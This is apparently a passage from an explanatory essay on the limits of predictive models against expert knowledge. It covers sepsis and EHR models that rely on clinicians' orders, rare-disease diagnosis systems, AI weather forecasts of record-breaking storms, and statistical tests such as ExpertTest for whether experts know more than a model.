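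A 2022 draft by Rambachan supports a narrower use of algorithms than the headline figures of 2018 might suggest. Rambachan simulated an algorithm that replaced error-prone judges only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, where the judges' mistakes occurred. The algorithm did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better, on a measure that combined missed court dates with the number of people in jail and assumed the worst case consistent with the missing outcomes. When the algorithm made all of these judges' decisions, the result depended on how much weight jailing received, and could be up to 25% worse. Judges may therefore use private information well in some cases while misreading the recorded facts in others.

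### Doctors' suspicions in the data

In the bail study, hidden knowledge affected which outcomes became known. It can also affect the features a model uses. Suppose the surgeons operate on all 1,000 patients, but order a clotting test for 40 of the 50 on the blood thinner because those patients mention the drug. They also order the test for 20 others. The records still omit the drug, but they include the test orders. A model that uses them will give the 60 patients with a test order a risk of 42% and everyone else a risk of 8%. The model will seem good at finding high-risk patients, mostly because it picks out the ones the surgeons were already worried about.

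Even the time of a test can contain this kind of information. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is seriously ill, so a test at that hour was itself a warning sign.

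Other tests showed the same pattern as white blood cell tests. In 118 of 174 types of test, the timing of the orders, including the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test, predicted survival more accurately than the results did. For 233 of 272 types, merely having had the test was associated with a patient's chance of survival. Most of these were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 were associated with a lower risk, including some that doctors order at routine check-ups.

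Doctors' suspicions don't explain all of this pattern. Agniel and colleagues point out that part of it arises because early-morning tests are more common among patients staying in hospital, and that clinic schedules may matter too. Sicker patients also tend to have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those with severe disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

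Patterns created by how staff order tests are easy to mistake for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that the rhythm arose at least partly because staff tested sicker patients more often.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues asked how well a model could predict outcomes from clinicians' actions without any test results. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The bills list what staff did on the first day, such as ordering a blood culture or giving a drug, but contain no measurements of the patient's condition. The model also received basic facts about the patient and the hospital.

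They compared its performance with that of published models that had used full medical records, including notes, vital signs and test results. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Outcome | Billing data | Full records |
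|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The full records helped, but less than one might expect from so much extra detail. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with similar performance may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". The comparison cannot establish this, because the two sets of models covered different patients and hospitals, and a model with access to vital signs may find the same sick patients without relying on doctors' actions. Doctors also sometimes act in response to problems that any monitor would detect.

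A model that relies on test orders can mislead the doctor who placed them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor may rule the condition out, but the model may still predict a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor treats this prediction as independent evidence, they count their own suspicion twice.

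### A sepsis model tested before doctors acted

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids can save lives. Epic, a large US supplier of medical record software, developed a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Because the model's inputs include antibiotics, a high score may result from treatment doctors have already started.

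In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked how well the model could predict sepsis before that point. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff might suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

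| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, Epic's model was no better than chance. Its earlier success may have come only partly from relying on their actions, because predicting sepsis sooner is harder for any model. Patients have fewer recorded measurements, and their symptoms may not have developed yet. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before any sign of treatment. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the simple model 0.09, which roughly suggests that more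 than half of the drop in Epic's model came from the earlier timing and the rest from losing the doctors' actions.

These results come from one hospital and an old version of the model. EHRIntelligence reports that Epic has since released version 2.0. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson for Epic, which sells the model, said several organisations had studied the same version with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Even if the model only detects what one doctor suspects, an alert could improve outcomes by reminding a busy colleague to act. But that benefit would still depend on a doctor having suspected something.

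A later paper, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, found a related problem in how researchers define the start of sepsis. In the study, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models use as their target. A model that predicts this moment 5 hours ahead would therefore typically do so 2 hours after the clinicians would have recommended antibiotics. In practice, clinicians might be slower, because reading a short case description is easier than noticing one sick patient on a busy ward.

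Some developers now check for this problem themselves. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists tests ordered on clinical suspicion as a source of bias. Its control analyses measure how much the model's predictions depend on which tests patients had, separately from the results.

### If the people are no longer there

A model that depends on people's knowledge may get worse when it replaces them. In the version of the operation example with clotting tests, the model gave the 60 patients who had the tests a risk of 42% and the others 8%. If the hospital stops having surgeons talk to patients beforehand, nobody hears about the blood thinner or orders the tests. The model then gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 8%, including the fifty on the blood thinner, whose risk is 60%. It predicts about 79 bleeds, and about 100 happen. The patients and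 the model are the same as before, but the clotting-test feature, which used to reflect what the surgeons knew, is now empty.

Selective labels have a similar effect. The model trained on the 955 patients was accurate as long as surgeons kept postponing operations for most people on the drug. If surgeons no longer make that decision, those patients have the operation too, and the bleeding rate rises from 7.6% to 10%.

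The care patients receive also affects their outcomes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note that a prediction of a patient's outcome assumes a certain standard of care. If nurses watch a group of fragile patients closely and prevent most complications, the data will show few complications in that group, and a model trained on the data will give those patients low risk scores. If a hospital then used the scores to justify less monitoring, it would remove the care that had kept complications low.

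These problems can start while people are still in charge. If doctors trust a sepsis model enough to wait for its alert before ordering a blood culture, the order can no longer help trigger the alert. New outcome data will eventually show that the model has become less accurate, but only after some patients have been treated too late.

A hospital can estimate part of this loss in advance by testing the model on data from before clinicians acted, as Kamran and colleagues did. It can also build a model that uses only information that would still be available without the doctors, such as vital signs from automatic monitors. Such a model would be more robust, but not necessarily accurate enough to be useful. The simple sepsis model in Michigan used nurses' scores but no doctors' orders. Before any sign of treatment, it performed barely better than chance, though a more sophisticated statistical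 model might predict better from the same measurements.

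## Rare and unprecedented events

A model can receive every relevant fact about a patient and still get the diagnosis wrong because its training data include few or no similar patients. A doctor may remember a single similar patient from 20 years ago, or use knowledge of how the body functions to work out what is happening. Human experts do better than models with some rare events but not others, and much depends on whether anyone has written about similar events before.

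### How rarity limits the data

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 50,000. A dataset of 100,000 people will contain two cases on average, but it may contain more or fewer. If cases occur independently, the probability that it contains none is

(1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 13.5%

About one in seven such datasets therefore contains no cases from which a model could learn to recognise the disease, and another 27% contain exactly one.

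Finding no cases doesn't show that the disease is absent. According to the *rule of three*, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the rate *p*. A hospital with no cases among 100,000 patients can rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 33,000, and the disease in the example is rarer than that.

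Testing a model on a rare disease takes a lot of data. Suppose a disease affects one person in 50,000, and a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its model detects more than 95% of the patients who have it. The model would have to detect the disease in 59 patients without a miss, because a model that detects exactly 95% would still get 58 in a row right 5.1% of the time, and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. Finding 59 patients would mean screening about 2.95 million people. If the model misses one patient, the developer needs 93 patients, which would mean screening about 4.65 million people. A patient registry can supply cases without mass screening, but everyone in a registry already has a diagnosis, so the hardest cases may be missing.

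Rarity also means that most alarms are false. Suppose a model detects 99% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a population of one million, it will probably flag all 20 people who have the disease, but also about 10,000 who don't, so only about 1 alarm in 500 is correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 50,000 people without the disease.

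The same model is much more useful in a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 100 has the disease. Of 10,000 patients there, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 99. Its flags are more reliable because doctors refer patients to the clinic who are more likely to be ill. The doctors may have noticed something that is not in the record, such as an odd remark or a strange way of walking.

### Three kinds of rare event

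An event can be rare for one doctor and still be well documented in medicine. With 8 billion people in the world, a disease that affects 1 in 50,000 has about 160,000 patients. A family doctor with 2,000 patients will probably never meet one, but there may be hundreds of published reports on the disease.

| Kind of event | Example | What there is to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Locally rare but well documented | A disease that a doctor meets once in a career | Hundreds of published cases |
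| Rare and poorly documented | A disease that researchers first described last year | A few reports, which may disagree |
| Unprecedented | A storm stronger than any on record | No cases, only knowledge of what causes storms |

Doctors, rather than AI systems, lack experience with rare diseases that are well documented. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most clinicians may see only a few rare-disease patients in their careers. A language model may have been trained on every published report of such a disease.

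Poorly documented diseases are also common as a group. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are over 7,000 known rare diseases and that 260 to 280 are added each year. A language model that finished training last year was not trained on anything about the newest ones, though it may be able to look them up.

Nobody can look up an unprecedented event. The pandemic was one for credit models, whose training data contained no lockdowns.

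### AI systems for rare diseases

DeepRare, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, is designed to use everything that is already known. A language model coordinates the work, starting from a patient's symptoms, given as ordinary text or as terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and any genetic data. It uses more than 40 tools to search the literature, find similar solved cases and analyse genes. It then drafts a list of possible diseases and looks for evidence for and against each one. If the evidence supports none of them, it searches again. The final list includes references for each suggestion.

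Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,401 cases of 2,919 diseases. On the public datasets, given only standard symptom terms, it ranked the correct disease first 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for the next best system, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepRare's accuracy varied widely by source. It was 74% on cases that scientists and patients had uploaded to a database, but 29% on records from a Boston hospital. Published cases tend to be more typical and better described than hospital cases.

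Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare achieved 100% accuracy for 1,013 diseases, but the datasets contain only about two cases per disease. By the same reasoning that led to the 59 patients, a system that gets two out of two cases right could still have a true accuracy as low as 22% for that disease. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that another figure in the work, 95.4%, measures how accurate specialists found DeepRare's references in 180 cases, not how often its diagnoses were right.

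Researchers also tested DeepRare against five doctors with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. According to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, the doctors and the system received the same 163 cases in the same form. The doctors could use search engines but not AI. Global Genes, a rare disease organisation, reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was correct in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the doctors. DeepRare's top five suggestions included the correct disease in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the doctors.

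This is a good test of capability asymmetry because both sides had the same information. But it can't show how the doctors would have done in their own clinics, where they could have learned more by examining the patients, asking about relatives or ordering a test. Somebody had also picked out the relevant facts beforehand, as in medical exam questions.

AI systems have only recently become good at diagnosing rare diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, still found language models less accurate than traditional software. Newer systems have since addressed two separate problems: missing facts about the patient and missing knowledge about the disease.

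*RareLens* (2026) indicates how much additional facts about the patient help. Its diagnostic system outperformed 11 language models, including GPT-5, on 8,567 cases. Its top five suggestions included the correct disease in 79.6% of cases when it used only what was known at the first visit, and in 96.1% after it received laboratory and imaging results. The test results eliminated about four fifths of the misses, with no change to the system.

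*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing knowledge about a patient's disease. Their system, liteOdyssey, gives a language model search tools and a written diagnostic procedure. Clinicians improved the procedure by reviewing the system's failures on 50 cases. The procedure includes an instruction to search for recently described diseases if something about the patient remains unexplained.

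| Cases | Language model alone | With procedure and tools |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,243 public test cases | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Those with recently described or poorly indexed diseases | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network | 16.7% | 20.4% |

The percentages show how often the correct disease came first. The language model had very little information about the poorly indexed diseases, but with the procedure and the tools it did as well on them as on the others. This suggests that a model can still diagnose a disease that is almost absent from its training data, as long as it can find a good description. DeepRare depends on outside records too. Nguyen and colleagues note that its accuracy on one set of published cases was 39.5% without its library of 67,795 solved cases, and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it.

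The last row is a reason not to rely on published cases. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is a US programme for patients whom ordinary medical investigation has failed to diagnose. liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first for only a fifth of the 515 patients in the study, all of whom the network's experts had eventually diagnosed. This doesn't prove that the experts reason better, because they could examine the patients and order more tests, and the study included only patients they had managed to diagnose. But even a low success rate can be valuable to people who have no diagnosis. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes a study in which this happened.

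### Storms missing from the training data

Researchers cannot easily test a medical model on an unprecedented disease because there are no cases to use. They can run a similar test in weather forecasting by removing all the strongest storms from a model's training data and then checking how well it forecasts them.

Meteorologists use the term *gray swan* for an event that is physically possible but has never been observed. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* explains that people would not predict such an event from history alone, but may foresee it by combining historical data with knowledge of physics. Traditional weather models use physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Most AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how conditions typically change over the next few hours, and forecast several days ahead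 by predicting a few hours at a time.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so for one version of the model they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data. For another version, they removed a quarter at random but kept the strong cyclones, to check whether having less data mattered in itself. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the highest category, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

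| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All cyclones of Category 3 to 5 | Much too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 |
| Cyclones of Category 3 to 5 in one ocean region | Weaker than with all the data, but often reaching Category 5 in that region |

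The model trained without strong cyclones did not learn from weak ones how strong cyclones behave. When a forecast started from an already strong cyclone, the model predicted that the cyclone would weaken towards the range in the training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, which would have falsely reassured people on the coast.

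The usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. This version forecast ordinary weather as well as the others, and it predicted the cyclones' paths, which depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, about as well. A simple automatic check could have caught some of the failures. If a forecast starts from a tropical cyclone with a pressure of 975 hPa, software can flag that the model's training data included none below 988 hPa. But the check would not have worked a day or two earlier, when the cyclone was still weak and looked like many others.

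The versions trained without strong cyclones from the North Atlantic or the western Pacific could still forecast that cyclones there would become very strong, because their training data included similar ones from elsewhere. On 3 of the 13 cyclones tested in the western Pacific, the version trained without that region's strong cyclones did about as well as the model trained on all the data. The training data for all versions also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water, while those other storms get theirs from temperature differences between air masses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

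The same thing seems to have happened in a real forecast. In April 2024, Dubai had nearly twice as much rain in 12 hours as at any time in the AI models' training data for that area. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast the storm well up to eight days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted too little rain. The models had probably learned from storms of the same type that brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The paper found no evidence that they had learned from weaker storms near Dubai.

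### Newer weather models

FourCastNet is an early AI weather model, and how far its failure applies to others is disputed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several later AI models with a leading physics-based one. The AI models were mostly better at forecasting temperature and wind overall, but the physics-based model was more accurate on local heat, cold and wind records at almost every forecast length. A local record could be a place's hottest June day since at least 1979. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each point on the map and each time of measurement separately. The AI models' errors grew steadily with the margin by which an event broke the record, as if something held their forecasts near the old maximum.

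Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, reject the general view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. Their Google DeepMind model learned from global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading global physics-based system. It also predicted wind speeds better than a specialised US hurricane model, and the US National Hurricane Center has begun using it. Averaging its wind speed forecasts with those of older models gave more accurate results than averaging the older models alone, but Alet and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still contribute a lot to these forecasts.

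*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of a related Google DeepMind model, FGN, that found a similar advantage for position but not for strength. FGN forecast the position of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based system did, but still underestimated their peak winds. A likely reason for the difference is that FGN learned from weather maps too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds, while the model of Alet and colleagues also learned from recorded wind speeds.

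These newer results show that AI can forecast very strong cyclones after training on similar ones. Neither group removed the strong cyclones from the training data, so their tests do not show how well AI would forecast a cyclone stronger than any in the records.

### Simulated cases

When real cases are missing, developers can try to make some up. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a model called RaDaR that was trained on 49,170 real cases and 104,666 generated by other language models.

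Simulated patients can help a model practise using what is already known, such as recognising a disease from a confusing description, but they can't add facts about the disease. Suppose doctors have described only three patients with a new disease, and all three had a rash. The true share of patients with a rash could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. If a developer generates 1,000 simulated patients from these reports and gives all of them a rash, the model will learn that a patient without a rash doesn't have the disease. The 1,000 patients contain no more evidence than the original three, and a test on similar simulated patients would not expose the mistake.

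Simulation has a better basis in weather forecasting, because physical equations apply to storms that have never happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the initial weather conditions that would make a simulated Fiona turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did before it struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm had a path like Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar possibilities for four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms for emergency planning and as training data.

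In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues warn that AI image-generation methods have not yet been shown to produce physically realistic extremes beyond their own training data. They consider physics-based simulations more promising, but AI weather models learn from the weather of the whole planet, so a strong simulated cyclone has to fit into that weather without creating impossible conditions around it. They suggest using a fast AI model to estimate which physics simulations are likely to produce an extreme storm, so that the slower physics-based model can be used mainly for those.

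### Whether people do better

People can work out that a broken leg will keep Professor Glotz at home without a record of what he did on past Fridays. This kind of causal reasoning is the best argument for human judgment about unprecedented events.

The results on record-breaking weather support part of the argument. Zhang and colleagues think the physics-based model did better because its equations still hold in conditions beyond anything in the past. The results favour knowledge of causes, but not people's intuition, since a computer solved the equations. Language models have also read a great deal about causes and can often reason about them. Causal reasoning is only as good as the theory behind it, and for centuries doctors had a detailed but wrong explanation of why bloodletting should work.

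People may also learn from a single example. A doctor who once treated a family poisoned by gas from a faulty heater may think of it years later when a couple both complain of headaches that go away at work. One example is enough because the doctor understands how the gas caused the symptoms, and so can tell which details of the first case matter. Without that understanding, a single case is weak evidence. If the only known patient with a disease had a rash, the share of all patients with the disease who get a rash could still be as low as 5%. AI systems can also use single examples if someone has written them down, as DeepRare does when it looks for similar solved cases. The doctor's advantage is greatest when the earlier case exists only in the doctor's memory.

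To use either ability, people first have to notice the rare event, and they are often bad at that. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied this in 2005 with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts their finding that people were much more likely to miss a target when targets were rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Later studies found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare.

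*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images, and that radiologists have missed up to 30% of targets and baggage screeners up to 95%. Rarity can't explain all of these misses, since a small tumour or a well-hidden weapon would be hard to see even if it were common. But targets are much rarer in real screening than in most experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks at well below 1%.

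The effect occurs partly because people want stronger evidence before they report a target they rarely see. This is partly sensible. Suppose a baggage screener detects 90% of weapons and wrongly stops 5% of harmless bags. If half of all bags contained a weapon, 95% of the screener's alarms would be correct. If only 3 bags in 1,000 did, 5% of the alarms would be correct. A screener who dislikes false alarms will raise fewer alarms and miss more weapons, even though a missed weapon may be far worse than an unnecessary search.

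People also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

The effect is hard to remove. In an earlier series of seven experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down, among other things. The only measure that helped people find more rare targets was adding short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also led to more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though a target's frequency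 still affected performance more than its reward did.

Software doesn't get bored, so it has an advantage in looking for rare things that somebody has already described. People may be able to reason about unprecedented events from causes, which is a reason to leave those events to them. However, someone who spends months confirming a model's correct forecasts or diagnoses may also get bored and miss the rare case that the model has never seen.

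## Testing whether experts know more than the model

When a doctor disagrees with a model, the doctor may know something the model doesn't, or may be wrong. Comparing their accuracy doesn't show which is true, because an expert with valuable information can still predict worse than the model, as in the blood thinner example.

Suppose somebody has to predict, yes or no, whether each of the 1,000 patients in that example will bleed. The model gives everyone a 10% risk, so its best prediction is that nobody will bleed, which is right for 900 patients. Doctor A has asked about medication and predicts bleeding for all 50 patients on the drug, but also for 200 others because they look frail, which in this example is unrelated to bleeding. Doctor B predicts bleeding for 250 patients on pure hunches. Doctor A is right about roughly 740 patients and Doctor B about 700. Both are less accurate than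 the model, but only Doctor A is sure to have identified every patient on the drug.

### Swapping the experts' predictions

Alur and colleagues developed a statistical test, ExpertTest, that can tell two such doctors apart. Its null hypothesis, which the data may or may not contradict, is

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

where *X* and *Y* are again the features and the outcome, *Ŷ* is the expert's prediction and ⊥ means "is independent of". In other words, for patients with the same features, the expert's prediction reveals nothing more about what will happen to them. This is true of Doctor B and false of Doctor A.

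The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases that have the same features, or features as similar as possible, using each case only once.
2. Count the expert's errors in these pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions but leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions with no more errors than the expert really made.

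An expert who uses only the features, plus some guesswork, could just as easily have given the two predictions in a pair the other way round, so swapping them should not change the number of errors on average. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the expert must have been telling apart patients who look identical in the data. When the pairs match exactly, the risk of a false positive is at most the level the researchers choose, such as 5%, plus 1/(*K* + 1), where *K* is the number of times the swapping is repeated.

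Most swaps change nothing. If a doctor made the same prediction for both patients, there is nothing to swap, and if both patients had the same outcome, a swap only moves an error from one to the other. With the 1,000 patients in 500 random pairs, the two doctors would on average get these results:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 1,000 | 740 | 700 |
| Pairs with two different predictions | 188 | 188 |
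| Pairs in which a swap adds errors | 31 | 17 |
| Pairs in which a swap removes errors | 11 | 17 |

For Doctor A, only about 1 repetition in 1,000 would have as few errors as the real predictions. For Doctor B, about half would.

Every swap that changes the number of errors either adds one missed bleed and one false alarm or removes one of each. So with yes-or-no predictions, the result is the same whether a miss is twice or a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. This makes the test easy to apply, but a doctor can also pass it with knowledge that is of no use.

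### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to hospitalise each patient. A standard tool for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine features, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can go home. The nine features do not include whether the patient takes blood thinners.

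The study treated hospitalising a patient as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes, and the doctors hospitalised 86%.

| Who goes to hospital | Accuracy | Admissions among patients with a bad outcome | Discharges among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
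| Those the doctors chose | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate cutoff was 24 percentage points more accurate than the doctors, but it would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who turned out to need care. The doctors' accuracy was low mostly because they were cautious. They were slightly more accurate than the equally cautious cutoff, a score above 0.

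With 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine features, 42 swaps raised the number of errors and 2 lowered it. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the features, the chance of a split at least this favourable to them would have been less than one in ten billion. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so a small study could easily have missed the effect, and an expert who fails the test may have done so because the study included too few patients.

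This is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information that the nine features lack, but not that they contained information unavailable to a model that reads the whole medical record, which may list the patient's drugs, earlier bleeds and other test results. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a model with 16 clinical and laboratory variables. On 7,166 patients from a separate health system, its AUC for death within 30 days was 0.882, compared with 0.768 for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Some of that gain may come from a better method rather than the extra variables, and death is only part of the outcome in the doctors' study. But the result shows that a model using recorded data can predict death much better than a nine-item score does.

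Running ExpertTest on the whole patient record would be difficult, because almost no two patients have identical records. Even with nine features, Alur and colleagues ran out of exact matches. When they paired as many patients as they could, 265 of the 1,808 pairs differed in some feature. The result was similar, with 66 swaps adding errors and 4 removing them. They also tried pairing patients with the same overall score, which makes matching much easier. But that version shows only whether doctors use information missing from the score, which a better model using the same nine features might capture.

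The test also can't show what the experts know. Suppose one of the three hospitals receives sicker patients and admits more of them. A decision to admit then partly reveals which hospital the patient went to, and this alone could produce a positive result. The model could use that information without a doctor's judgment, since the hospital's name is easy to add as a feature.

### When the decision changes the outcome

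ExpertTest assumes that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome. The bleeding study comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether a patient needs an urgent procedure. But the specialist can only treat patients who are in hospital. The researchers also could not track patients who went home and later visited a different health system, so they recorded these patients as having no bad outcome. Admission itself could therefore have made a recorded bad outcome more likely, which would look like expertise.

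The problem is larger for experts whose job is to change outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to student advisers at Georgia State University. Software flagged students at risk of dropping out, and advisers who met them chose from 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a course schedule or sending the student to a careers counsellor. The programme had raised the six-year graduation rate by 7% in a randomised trial at the university, though Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions with a significant benefit.

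The researchers asked whether an adviser's choice was related to a student's later grades or enrolment after accounting for the recorded features. It was for five kinds of help, which they estimate made up about two thirds of all the help advisers gave. Testing 20 kinds at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive per outcome, so chance probably doesn't explain all five. The advisers' notes also contain information about money problems, career goals and personal circumstances that the software did not have.

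This still doesn't prove that the advisers chose well. If they recommended tutoring to random students and tutoring helped everyone equally, tutored students would do better than otherwise identical ones, and the advisers would pass the test without knowing anything the algorithm doesn't. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that experts target their actions well. Good targeting requires that the action works, that the expert uses context the algorithm lacks to choose whom to help, and that the benefit depends on that context. An experiment could check this by comparing the students advisers pick for tutoring with students picked at random.

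### Patients an algorithm cannot tell apart

Since exact matches are rare, a later method uses a looser idea of what it means for two patients to look the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start by choosing a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain size. They then divide patients into groups within which no model in the class has much success at predicting the outcome. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if every model *f* in the class satisfies

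|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ *α*

where *α* is a small number and the covariance, Cov, measures how far predictions and outcomes rise and fall together. If an expert's judgments still follow the outcomes within such a group, the expert adds something that the models cannot. This may be contextual information, or it may be a better way of reading the same features, so the method doesn't separate information asymmetry from capability asymmetry unless the class of models is very rich.

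The method also uses the judgments by fitting a separate line in each group to predict the outcome from what the expert said. The line's average squared error in a group is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*. The 1,000 patients form a single group because no model can distinguish them. For a doctor who picks out exactly the 50 on the blood thinner, the covariance is 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.025, which guarantees an improvement of 0.0025. The error actually falls by about 0.013, from 0.090 to 0.077, so the guarantee can be much smaller than the real improvement.

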